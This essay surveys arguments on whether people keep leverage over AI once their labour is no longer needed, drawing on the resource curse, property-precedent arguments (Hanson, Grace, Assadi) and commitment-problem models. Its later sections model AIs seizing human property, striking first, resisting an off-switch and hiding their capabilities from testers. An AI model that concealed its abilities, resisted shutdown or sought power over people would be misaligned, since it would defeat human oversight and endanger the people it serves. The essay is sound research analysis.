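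Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat build a welfare state, while those who feel safe keep the money. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power during a serious rebellion. In the baron's calculation, too, the merchants' ability to hurt him could make up for his not needing them.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment either. Only about one in ten of Qatar's residents are citizens. The government could replace most of their work and collects little tax from them, yet it gives them free health care and well-paid public jobs. Migrants do most of the work the country depends on, but on much worse terms. Employers need migrants as a group but can easily replace any one of them, while the ruling family wants citizens' political support.

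### Norway, where the institutions came first

Norway is the most encouraging case. It discovered a major oilfield in 1969, and its government now gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine. The state saves its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries.

Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised Norway's finance ministry, warns against treating Norway as a model for countries at a very different stage of development. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already relatively democratic did not.

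Botswana's history suggests that a country need not be rich to manage this. It became independent in 1966 as one of the poorest countries in the world and discovered diamonds a year later. It has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it handed over power peacefully. Venezuela's democracy, by contrast, lasted about 40 years and then decayed under a president who had large oil revenues to spend.

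*The Intelligence Curse* contrasts Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo to show that good institutions made the difference. An online commenter objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show this, which seems right about any single pair of countries. Masi and Ricciuti's results are better evidence, though few established democracies have made large discoveries.

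Norway's government also never stopped needing Norwegians' work and taxes. If 30% of its revenue comes from oil, most of the other 70% still depends on people having jobs and businesses. A government that ignored its voters would endanger its main source of income. So Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large new source of money, but not whether they would survive if citizens contributed nothing.

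### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do to every country what oil did to some. In their account, states and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because states and economies need human labour to function. They think the need for labour may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that states became more responsive as they came to need taxes and soldiers. They also attribute public education and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated armies.

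On this view, people can lose control without any AI rebelling, because companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't, and governments fear falling behind other governments. Individuals and firms may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would make people less useful even sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that one institution could correct another. For example, the state could redistribute income to workers who had lost theirs. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone $30,000 a year. People would no longer depend on employers, but they would depend on the government, which could cut payments to a town that protested. The town would have no taxes to withhold in return. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people's welfare would then depend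 on keeping control of a state that also needed them less and less.

This is a good reason not to rely on redistribution alone, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. Pensioners depend on government payments and do very little of the work, yet in most democracies politicians are especially reluctant to offend them, because they have votes and younger people expect to be old one day. The paper gives examples of influence working against the public, such as the tobacco industry's campaigns, but does not estimate how strong the feedback effects it describes would be compared with elections.

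Drago and Laine focus more narrowly on incentives, arguing that governments and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. AI that could replace human labour would remove the first reason and might weaken the second. The state would have less to gain from paying for schools, for example, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in the wealthy OECD countries in 2022, compared with oil's share of about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached a share like oil's, they would see it as a sign that the curse had begun. The measure could mislead, since these taxes might also rise because voters had won a share of AI's profits.

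Drago and Laine expect the incentive to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which is why Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries, but AI would keep improving. Their argument also implies that AI companies would be harder to tax than oil. A government can tax an oilfield heavily because the oilfield can't move, but a government that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind countries that didn't.

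They argue that the Omani route, in which rulers provide welfare because they fear revolt, doesn't produce lasting concessions. A ruler who gave way could later return to repression, and AI surveillance and cheap drones might remove the threat of an uprising. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

The reader who objected to the Norwegian comparison also found the scenario implausible, because it seems to require AI progress to stop after AI can do every job but before it becomes dangerous, and a few companies or states to stay roughly level from then on. This is a fair criticism of the idea that human elites would enjoy the profits indefinitely, but Drago and Laine say only that humans would probably control the powerful institutions "at least for a while". If the AIs later stopped obeying, the owners would become as dispensable as everyone else.

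*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* accepts that the danger is real but argues that elected parliaments could not resist it, and proposes permanent citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. These might be harder for AI companies to capture, because their members have no election campaigns to fund. But an assembly also needs somebody to carry out its decisions, so it would help only if people set it up while governments still had to listen to them.

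The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats it as a tail risk, unlikely but very damaging, whereas Drago and Laine call it the default. The history of resource states can't settle that disagreement, because their outcomes differ as widely as those of Norway and Equatorial Guinea.

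### No past ruler could do without people

In late 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah. Within months, output fell from nearly six million barrels a day to a small fraction of that. The Shah had enormous oil revenues and a large, well-equipped army, but he still needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers willing to fire on crowds. On 11 February 1979, the army declared itself neutral, and his government fell the same day.

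Rulers of oil states may be able to ignore most of the population, but every one of them has needed people to run the wells, guard the palace and keep the accounts. These workers may refuse an order that would hurt their families or neighbours. A ruler can hire foreigners for some of these jobs, as several Gulf states do, but foreigners can also stop working. Oil states also depend on customers abroad, most of whom live in economies that still run on human labour.

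Kulveit and colleagues argue that even history's worst governments eventually collapsed if they failed to meet the basic needs of the people they relied on, and that AI could remove this limit. If partly losing the need for people led to the conditions in Equatorial Guinea, losing it entirely could lead to worse.

That may be true, but it goes well beyond the evidence. The effects of falling need have varied too much, even between countries with the same oil income, for us to predict what happens when need reaches zero. An oil state also resembles a human ruler with obedient AI much more than it resembles an AI that acts for itself. The ruler has familiar desires for wealth and security, and we have centuries of evidence about what such people do when nobody can stop them. An AI might have goals that no dictator has had, or might care about people more reliably than any sultan. Its developers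 have at least some influence over its character, whereas the people of Equatorial Guinea had no say in their president's.

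## Would AIs respect human property to protect their own?

If AIs no longer feared or needed people, only their own values and other AIs could still restrain them. Robin Hanson, Katja Grace and Guive Assadi have each argued that other AIs might be enough. If many AIs owned property and relied on the law to protect it from one another, each would have a selfish reason not to rob people, and to stop others from doing so, because robbing people would weaken that law. This reason would hold even if people were neither useful nor dangerous. People would be in the position of Dov, whom the farmers help because of the leverage the farmers have over each other.

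### Why short people don't kill tall people

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a world of uploads, human minds copied into computers. To explain why uploads might leave ordinary people alone, he asked what stops all the short people from killing all the tall people tonight. One answer is that many short people are blond, and the blond people might be killed next. Another is that short and tall people are often friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring countries, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live among ordinary people, and to lend and sell to them through the institutions everyone already used.

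In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring abroad. A retiree has no skills to sell, so she doesn't care whether the locals need her work. She wants low prices and neighbours who respect her property. He thought people could live well on their savings if the robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

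Many of his readers expected the robots to exterminate everyone instead. The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson asked why workers don't exterminate retirees now. Workers would have to agree on it, which takes effort, so the retirees would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once would make it easier to do again, so each worker would have more reason to fear being the next victim. Retirees who were well integrated into society would also hear about the plan early, and could retaliate or suggest robbing somebody else.

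### Law as a standing majority

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, was at first sceptical of Hanson's view but came to partly agree with it. She argues that where there are many AIs and many people, law works as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom somebody else tries to dominate. An AI alone with a person who couldn't fight back would seem to have every reason to rob them, but under this promise it would face a group much stronger than itself. Even completely powerless people could be safe, provided enough powerful agents kept the promise and nobody could easily organise a majority to break it.

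Organising that majority is risky, because the plotters have to reveal themselves. If an AI needs 50 others to join it, and each has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, the chance that all 50 keep quiet is about 8%. If a few AIs hold most of the power and the plotter needs only two others, the chance is about 90%.

Copies of one model would probably all react the same way. If the 50 were copies, the chance of success would be closer to 95% than to 8%. The chance therefore depends on how many AIs decide independently, and a world with a billion running AIs might have only five or six that do.

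### Does the law protect retirees, or do their children?

The safety of retirees is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems. Grace suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely and nothing else would change. If so, retirees may be safe partly because they can vote and partly because people feel affection for them, which an AI might not.

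Grace suggests looking instead at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. She thinks they usually fare better with the law than without it, though it often protects them badly, and she says she hasn't looked into this extensively. Courts carry out the wills of the dead even though the dead can do nothing for anyone, but their heirs are alive and can sue.

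The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, argues that affection matters less than people think. By his estimate, Americans with six-figure incomes give roughly 20% of their income to old people, most of whom they have never met. They pay because breaking the law or emigrating would be worse. He thinks AIs might support people for the same reason, if the burden was bearable. This explains why an individual taxpayer pays, but not why taxpayers as a group don't vote to stop, and AIs might be able to stop as a group.

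A commenter on Patel's essay objects that groups which lost all their economic power have rarely kept political power, citing the European aristocracy. That seems right about political power, but some aristocracies have done better at keeping their property. Guy Shrubsole estimated in *Who Owns England?* (2019) that aristocratic and gentry families still own about 30% of the land in England, long after they stopped governing it. Russian nobles, however, lost their property within a few years of the 1917 revolution.

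### Alaska and the fear of becoming obsolete

Assadi's 2026 version starts with Alaska. The property there, excluding what the federal government owns, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking the property would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. American households own more than $150 trillion, so sharing out Alaska would make them less than 1% richer, and even a small loss of confidence could cost them more than that.

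To show how large such losses can be, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the policy didn't cause all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the factories and grew the grain. Taking property from people who produced nothing would not directly reduce output, and would harm the economy only if it made the AIs that did the work fear for their own property.

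Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, asked why taking human property would frighten AIs, since they could decide to rob only those who do no useful work. Assadi answered that every working AI may one day stop being useful too. He imagines weak, medium and strong AIs dividing the work among them after people have retired. The weak AIs are still useful, but they can see that newer models will replace them. They will want to keep their savings, which they would eventually lose under a rule that only the useful may own property.

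This version does not require AIs to share human values or to want anything that people can make or do. Salib and Goldstein's game, by contrast, depends on trade with people. Assadi expects developers to align the first AIs fairly easily, but thinks later ones may drift from human values. People would then come to rely less on the AIs' good intentions and more on the AIs' own interest in secure property.

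### How much risk would deter an AI?

Suppose an AI owns property worth 100, and its share of the proceeds from robbing people would be worth 5. If the robbery raises its chance of losing its own property by more than 5 percentage points, its average loss exceeds its gain, so it should refrain. If its share would be only 0.1, a rise of just over 0.1 points is enough to deter it.

Now suppose that people still own most things and the AI's share of the property seized from them would be 900. If it could use the 900 before anyone took it away, even the certain loss of its own 100 would leave it 800 ahead, so no level of risk would deter it. If it would lose the 900 as well, its chance of losing everything would have to rise by more than 90 percentage points to deter it.

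Suppose AIs took people's property, divided it in proportion to what each AI already owned, and could later lose it along with the rest of their property. As a rule of thumb, the rise in the risk of that loss needed to deter them is about equal to the share of all property that people hold. A smaller rise would deter an AI that cared more about keeping what it had than about getting more.

The precedent argument is therefore weakest when people own a lot compared with AIs, which is the case critics usually have in mind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the mice own most of the city. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* (Lermen, 2026) asks readers to imagine being a superintelligent AI that can either keep the universe or hand it to the lesser species that built it. Few would hand it over. But if many AIs of similar strength already owned 99.9% of the universe between them, they might well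 leave people the rest.

Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most property anyway, by earning wages and investing them, but this could take a long time. Suppose AIs begin with 10% of all property and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while people's grow by 5%. People's share would take about 39 years to fall from 90% to 5%. If people lost their other leverage after 15 years, they would still own about 55% of all property and have no way to defend it. The more successfully people invested in AI companies, the longer they would own a large share of property that they couldn't defend.

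Whether an AI should join in robbing people also depends on how much doing so would raise its own risk of being robbed. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete while it still owns property. It puts the probability that newer AIs would rob an obsolete one at 2% if AIs have always respected human property, and at 20% if they have robbed people. Joining in would then raise its risk by 9 points (half of 18), so it should refuse a gain worth 5% of its property. But newer AIs might think that robbing a person has little to do with robbing an AI. If the probability rose only from 2% to 4%, joining in would add just 1 point to its risk, and the AI should accept the gain.

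### A line with every AI on the safe side

Grace saw this problem in her own argument. If AIs robbed a group with an obvious boundary, and no other group had such a clear one, the robbery might look like a special case and give nobody much reason to expect another. A rule against owners who do no useful work threatens any AI that might become obsolete, but a rule that removes property rights only from people does not, because every AI keeps its rights whether or not it is useful.

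In Tudor England, seizures of property were followed by more seizures, but mainly from owners who resembled the first victims. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their property, which made up around a quarter of the country's landed wealth. In 1547 the government took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Ordinary landowners did not stop farming for fear of being next, and many bought monastic land from the Crown. White Georgians similarly seem to have been happy to take Cherokee farms without fearing for their own. If AIs seized human property, an obsolete AI might be in danger of losing its own, as the chantries were after 1540, or it might have as little to worry about as the ordinary landowners did.

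Assadi asks why the division would be between AIs and people when many others are possible. Coalitions might include both, or AIs might divide among themselves. He points out that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and that current AIs don't seem to have a culture especially alien to ours.

Assadi accepts, though, that people could make the line between themselves and AIs obvious by denying AIs any rights. Slave revolts have sometimes led to massacres of free people in general, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there. An AI that can't own property has none to protect, so the precedent argument gives it no reason to respect human property. American and European law already draws the line that Assadi wants to avoid, because it allows people, but not AIs, to own property.

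### AIs that never become obsolete

Filan also asked what would happen if progress stopped. AIs might eventually find every improvement that physics allows, and the best of them would then have no successor to fear.

If everyone knew in advance which generation of AIs would be the last, even the first might not need to respect human property to protect its own. The last generation could rob the one before it without worrying about its own future. The second-to-last would expect to be robbed whatever it did, so it would gain nothing from setting a good example and could rob the generation before it. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier generation, back to the first, which could rob humans.

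Assadi replied that the end of progress seems very far away, and that even then an AI could become obsolete, because tastes and ways of organising companies would keep changing. The AI best at making one kind of toy bracelet might not be best at making whatever children wanted next. As long as no AI could rule out being replaced, each would still have some reason to care about precedent.

Assadi gives a different reason why AIs that could not become obsolete might respect human property. Filan imagined such AIs doing 60% of the work, weaker AIs doing 40% and people doing none. Assadi thinks that robbing people would frighten the weaker AIs, who might strike or demand higher pay. Suppose the strong AIs pay the weaker ones 40 a year and could gain 3 a year by taking people's property. If the weaker AIs responded by demanding 10% more, the strong AIs would have to pay an extra 4 a year, which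 is more than they gained.

Filan suggested that the strong AIs might rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. That would be more tempting than conquering Alaska, because Americans can't fill Alaska with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could leave nothing worth taking. Small models may also always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case strong AIs that took over their computers would have to build new ones. Filan thought owners would guard valuable computers better, and both agreed that they didn't know.

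According to this reply, people are safe because the strong AIs depend on the weaker AIs or fear them. People need no leverage of their own, but the weaker AIs must have some and must treat an attack on people as a warning to themselves.

### Inspecting minds

Precedents matter to AIs that have to guess how others will behave. If you see your business partner rob a stranger, you may worry that he will rob you. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would draw the same lesson from seeing another AI take human property. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his own barn. An AI could likewise take what people own and still be honest with other AIs.

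AIs might also have better evidence than past behaviour for deciding whether to trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. The AIs could also jointly build a new AI that both sides trusted to represent their interests. People could not join such arrangements, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

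Several parties could build an AI to enforce an agreement between them, which Assadi calls a *treaty bot*. He thinks treaty bots might help, but one party could hide a weakness in the design, and less sophisticated parties might be unable to check it. Neural networks are hard to understand even for the AI that runs on them, so exchanging code would not reveal what either side intended. He also argues that greater intelligence would not remove the problem, because even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when each has information it can't safely reveal, or when neither can bind its future self.

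AIs could do without human property rights if they had another way to protect their own property that worked about as well, even if they cooperated imperfectly. Assadi's point about less sophisticated parties is more promising. If only the most advanced AIs could inspect a treaty bot, weaker AIs would be excluded along with people and would have the same reason to want a general rule.

There is little evidence about how independent AIs would deal with each other. The 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated, but they all came from one developer and had no property to lose.

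### Ants, pigs and the ice cream seller

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people give animals only the rights that suit human values and tastes. If AIs came to see us as we see animals, they could treat us the same way.

Assadi answers with Grace's example of ants, which could do useful jobs such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but nobody can explain the work to them or offer them wages. People can understand a trade, so AIs could make agreements with them. Filan replies that AIs may have ways of cooperating that we couldn't understand, just as ants can't understand a contract. Assadi thinks this already happens among people. A man who sells ice cream on the beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure, but both own property under the same law, and Amazon does not take his cart. However, the example leaves out the police, who would protect the seller from Amazon.

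Pigs are a harder case for Assadi. They show clearly that they don't want to die, and people kill them anyway. Filan said that if the precedent argument were sound, people should already be sparing pigs for fear of setting a bad example to future AIs.

Assadi replied that pigs don't follow a rule against killing, so sparing them would not be part of a mutual arrangement. He also said that most people have never considered that AIs might succeed them, whereas AIs will know that newer AIs are coming. But Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk have thought about this a lot, and most of them still eat meat. This is only informal evidence, and they may doubt that any future AI will care what they eat. Still, if they don't expect their treatment of pigs to affect how AIs treat them, an AI might not expect its treatment of people to affect how other AIs treat it.

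### One AI, or only a few

The argument fails completely if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, because that AI would have no peers to fear. Grace and Assadi both accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that one AI will win by being first, or that several will merge or build a common successor, though they say this is hard to judge.

Assadi thinks the danger comes mainly from an AI that improves itself very quickly. He uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks it is about equally likely that *r* has been above or below 1 in recent years. He expects it to be lower in a sudden acceleration, because there would be no time to build more chips and AIs would have to produce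 their own training data. He therefore gives such an acceleration a 5 to 10% chance.

He wrote this before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI. A speedup of this size is far from an explosion, but it makes a low estimate harder to defend.

Even Assadi, the argument's main advocate, told AXRP that he would put the risk of extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10% if people gave AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. A society with only three or four independent AIs would not be much safer than one with a single dominant AI, because so few could easily agree to change the rules.

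### A small risk, repeated

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson applied his argument to "ems", his later name for uploads. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib (2016), called the argument much weaker than it looks. In another Econlib post, he argued that ems might live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would soon add up.

Suppose ems run 1,000 times as fast as people. A 25-year generation lasts about nine days, so about 40 generations go by each year. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of turning on people, the risk is about 4% a year and 63% over 25 years. This assumes that the risk per generation never changes. It might fall if a rule became harder to break after lasting hundreds of generations, or rise if people's property suddenly became more valuable to the ems.

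The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will try to rob people. If each has a 0.5% chance of trying, as Filan supposed, the chance that at least one of 100 independent AIs tries is about 39%. Filan also supposed that one success would make others more likely to follow. Assadi agreed that such a chain reaction was possible, but thought the other AIs might police the first offender to protect the system.

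AIs could also take people's property legally, through taxes. If they outvoted people, they could tax all land at the rent its most productive user would pay. Someone living on a plot that could hold several hundred server racks might then owe far more than her income. The same tax would ruin any obsolete AI that owned land, so some AIs might vote against it. A tax that exempted AIs would be another carve-out.

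### Conditions that both sides could accept

Both sides could probably agree that the precedent argument is more likely to work if many AIs make their own decisions and none can defeat the rest combined, because each would then have others to fear. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that things will turn out that way.

Change would also have to be gradual, so that AIs acquired property under existing law while they still needed people and continued to rely on that law afterwards. They would remain unsure which of them would become obsolete first. Gradual change would also give them time to accumulate property, making human property less tempting by comparison.

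People and AIs would have to belong to the same groups and live under one legal system. Hanson recommends in Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both. He also wants the same institutions to settle disputes among robots and disputes between robots and people. People would have to follow the rules too. Assadi is not at all optimistic about a world in which people go around attacking AIs.

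If people own 30% of a company's shares and AIs own 70%, the same register records both, and an AI shareholder may not want anyone to start deleting entries. But it would be easy to delete only the people's entries. It would be harder if AIs had lent money to the human shareholders and taken their shares as collateral, because the lenders would lose that collateral if the shares were cancelled.

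## Can people bind AI before their leverage is gone?

AIs would have most reason to respect human property if they had joined human institutions while they still needed people. During that period, people can also refuse to let AI become independent, which gives them bargaining power. They could let development continue in return for a promise that AI will leave them a good share of what it produces. But the AI would have to keep that promise after people could no longer enforce it.

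### A promise that falls due too late

Suppose people and an AI have an arrangement that gives each side 50. People can halt further development and keep this split. If they let development continue, the AI becomes independent and gains bargaining power, and people end up with 20 while the AI gets 280. People prefer 50 to 20, so they halt development, even though the total is then 100 instead of 300.

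The AI could offer to leave people 80 and keep 220, which would be better for both sides than a halt. But once the AI is independent, it can gain another 60 by breaking its promise. People foresee this, so they halt anyway. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. It can arise even if both sides are rational and well informed and the AI is sincere when it makes the offer.

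People don't need to be certain that the AI will keep its promise. If they think it will do so with probability q, they can expect 80q + 20(1 − q), which is more than 50 when q is above one half. If the AI promised 140, q would only need to be above one quarter. But the AI would gain 120 by breaking that promise, so the more generous promise is harder to believe. If a broken promise meant extinction rather than an income of 20, most people would want far better odds.

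The AI can't solve the problem by paying in advance, because most of the 300 won't exist until development goes ahead. It could hand over the 50 it has now, but it might be able to take that back later.

### Power that shifts too fast

Political scientists worked out this idea to explain wars. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why leaders fight when war destroys things the two sides could have shared. One answer is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. Another is that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

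In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on uncertainty about the other side's strength and resolve to explain war. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually have a good idea of both. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Better measurement of what AI can do would therefore remove only one cause of conflict.

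Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of several kinds of commitment problem. Suppose two countries divide an income of 100 a year for two years. A war would destroy a fifth of each year's income and give the winner the rest. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning today, so it expects 112 over the two years from fighting now (70% of 80, twice). If its chance will fall to 40% next year, it can count on 32 then (40% of 80), so a payment of 80 this year is enough to keep the peace.

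If the declining country's chance of winning a war will fall to 10%, it can count on only 8 next year. Even if it received all of this year's income, its total would be just 108, so it fights. Both countries would be better off if the declining country got 115 and the rising one got 85. But the rising country would then have to hand over 15 next year, when it would need to give only 8 to avoid a war.

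Simon Goldstein, Salib's co-author on AI rights, thinks the shift in power between people and AI could be exceptionally large and fast. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, he points to steady gains from more data and computing power, abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and AI that helps improve AI. People might attack before the shift, as Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. An AI that expected such an attack might strike first.

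He also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at a line both can recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so a war with them may have no such line.

Some of this depends on how sudden the changes are. Goldstein's evidence for abruptly emerging abilities dates from 2022, and Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued a year later that much of the abruptness came from how researchers scored the tests. If AI's power grows quickly but smoothly, both sides have more chances to adjust the terms. Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, as he does in his work with Salib.

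### Knowing when to stop

Mohseni models the same problem between people and AI. In his fifth proposition, people halt development whenever a later agreement with the AI would leave them with less than they have now. They are more likely to halt if the AI will be more independent, bargain harder, or be able to hurt people more if talks fail. If the AI could commit to a share in advance, people would halt only when no available deal would leave both sides better off than halting.

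Alignment can replace the binding promise, but a moderate amount of it may make matters worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, people halt wastefully in 65% of the situations he tries when the AI doesn't care about them at all. With an alignment of 0.8, the figure rises to 86%, because the AI treats people so well at first that they have more to lose. It falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. (The percentages count the combinations he chose to test and are not forecasts.)

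People also have to know how capable the AI is. Suppose an AI values being allowed to continue at 100 and loses 5 by pretending to be less capable. Testers will halt it if it is honest or if they see through the pretence, so a failed attempt leaves it only 5 worse off than honesty would. It will therefore hide its abilities unless testers catch more than 95% of such attempts. A well-meaning AI has the same incentive, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it was hostile. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone, since that rewards concealment. A heavy extra penalty for hiding would also help, as long as people could impose it.

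All of this treats people as a single decision-maker who can halt AI at will. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 stopped only one company. If one of ten companies developing AI halts, it gives up its own profits and the other nine carry on. The greater danger may then be that no one can halt and people get the 20, rather than that people halt unnecessarily.

### Holding on to chips and power

People might avoid having to trust the AI by keeping it dependent on them. It needs chips and electricity, and people could try to keep control of both.

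Suppose three countries can each make all the chips an AI needs. The chips are worth 60 to the AI and cost 10 to make. If the countries compete, each undercuts the others until the price is about 10, and the seller gains nothing. If they sell only as a group, they can charge up to 60. But if the group charges 45 and splits the revenue and costs equally, each member makes a profit of just under 12. Any member could make 20 by offering to supply all the chips alone for 30.

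Mohseni's eighth proposition is the general result that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, none of them gains by supplying it, however badly the AI needs it. So the AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only at a chokepoint.

The leverage then belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control what the AI depends on. They stay above their pre-AI baseline until the AI is 92% independent, even if it doesn't care about them at all. To do the same, everyone else needs the AI to have an alignment of 0.81 when it is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90% independent. This gap comes from assuming that the majority bargains less well and would suffer more in a conflict. When Mohseni gives the majority the small group's advantages, it needs no alignment from an AI that is half independent. Still, his original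 assumptions seem realistic if the small group is a chip company or a government with its own army.

People can use chips as a chokepoint only until AI can make its own. To preserve that chokepoint, they would have to keep AI from running the whole supply chain, even after AI could run it better than they could. Each country would be tempted to let AI run it anyway, because the first to do so would get cheaper chips.

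People could instead keep the power to do damage, which doesn't depend on the AI needing anything they make. For instance, chips might stop working unless a human authority renewed a code every month. That could restrain even a self-sufficient AI, as long as it couldn't forge the code or replace the chips. But Goldstein points out that an AI has reason to resist an off-switch, because agreeing to one weakens it in every later dispute. Powell describes the same kind of problem with the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would be stronger in the next round of bargaining.

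Deterrence also has to go on forever. Powell notes that a state may choose to fight because arming itself indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If guarding the off-switch cost people 3 units a year, the total at a discount factor of 0.95 would be worth 60 units today, so a single confrontation with an expected cost of 40 might look cheaper.

### Giving AI rights early

Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AIs legal rights early would let people and AIs believe each other's promises. An AI now has little reason to trust people, who could promise to keep it running and then delete it. If it could sue, it would have less reason to strike first or hide what it can do.

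Rights could make the AI's promises more believable too, because an AI with property has something to lose. In the example, it gains 60 by breaking its promise to leave people 80. If it kept 100 in accounts that a court could seize, it would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, so it would have a reason to keep it even if neither side cared about the other.

This works only while the court can reach the accounts. An AI that runs the banks, or that can fight off anyone who comes to collect, no longer risks losing the 100. Mohseni thinks a binding arrangement is most likely to succeed if people make it while they still have leverage. The timing affects what terms they can get but doesn't guarantee that the terms will last. The Kiowas could still fight when they obtained their rule that three-quarters of the men had to sign, and Congress ignored the rule after they lost that ability.

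Granting AI rights early also takes away some of people's leverage. If an AI can sue to prevent being switched off, people may lose the option of halting it, but if they keep that option, the AI has less reason to trust them. One possible compromise is to let people halt an AI but require them to compensate it, though compensation is worth little to an AI that will never run again.

Kolt also warns that AIs with broad rights might do what companies did after gaining legal recognition, and become powerful enough to shape the laws that govern them, sometimes against the public interest. Goldstein would consider going further and letting AIs take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. That might give them a peaceful way to settle disputes. But AIs that can copy themselves could soon outnumber human voters, and people would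 then depend on constitutional limits that an AI majority might be able to change.

Early rights might therefore get both sides through the period when each can still hurt the other. After that, the promise would need support from the AI's own values or from other AIs with a stake in the same law.

### AI that obeys the law for its own sake

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers give AI agents a strong motivation to obey the law, one that holds even when an agent's user tells it to break the law.

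Older proposals tried to translate a few rules into code. Today's models can read laws and reason about them fairly well, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to find the relevant rules, notice when they change, and ask a lawyer about hard cases. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agent without making it a legal person or giving it any rights.

Suppose a minister tells an AI agent to open the tax files of journalists who have criticised him. A law-following agent would refuse. An agent that is loyal to its user but indifferent to law would work out how likely the minister is to get caught. The preprint of *Law-Following AI* calls this second kind of agent an "AI henchman" and compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It will obey many laws, but only because breaking them would hurt its user's interests, much as Holmes's "bad man"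 obeys the law only to avoid the consequences for himself.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and the basic rules on harming others. They don't ask for perfect obedience to every law, and would let an agent take some legal risks. They think the case for requiring obedience is strongest in government, where officials and the state are often immune from lawsuits. A government would have to demonstrate that an agent follows the law before using it. They also suggest keeping AI henchmen, agents that would break the law for their users, off large computing systems, since some customers will want such agents.

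An AI that was really disposed to obey the law would leave people their income of 80, even though it could safely take back 60. People who thought AI was more likely than not to have this disposition could let development continue, at least if the worst outcome was an income of 20.

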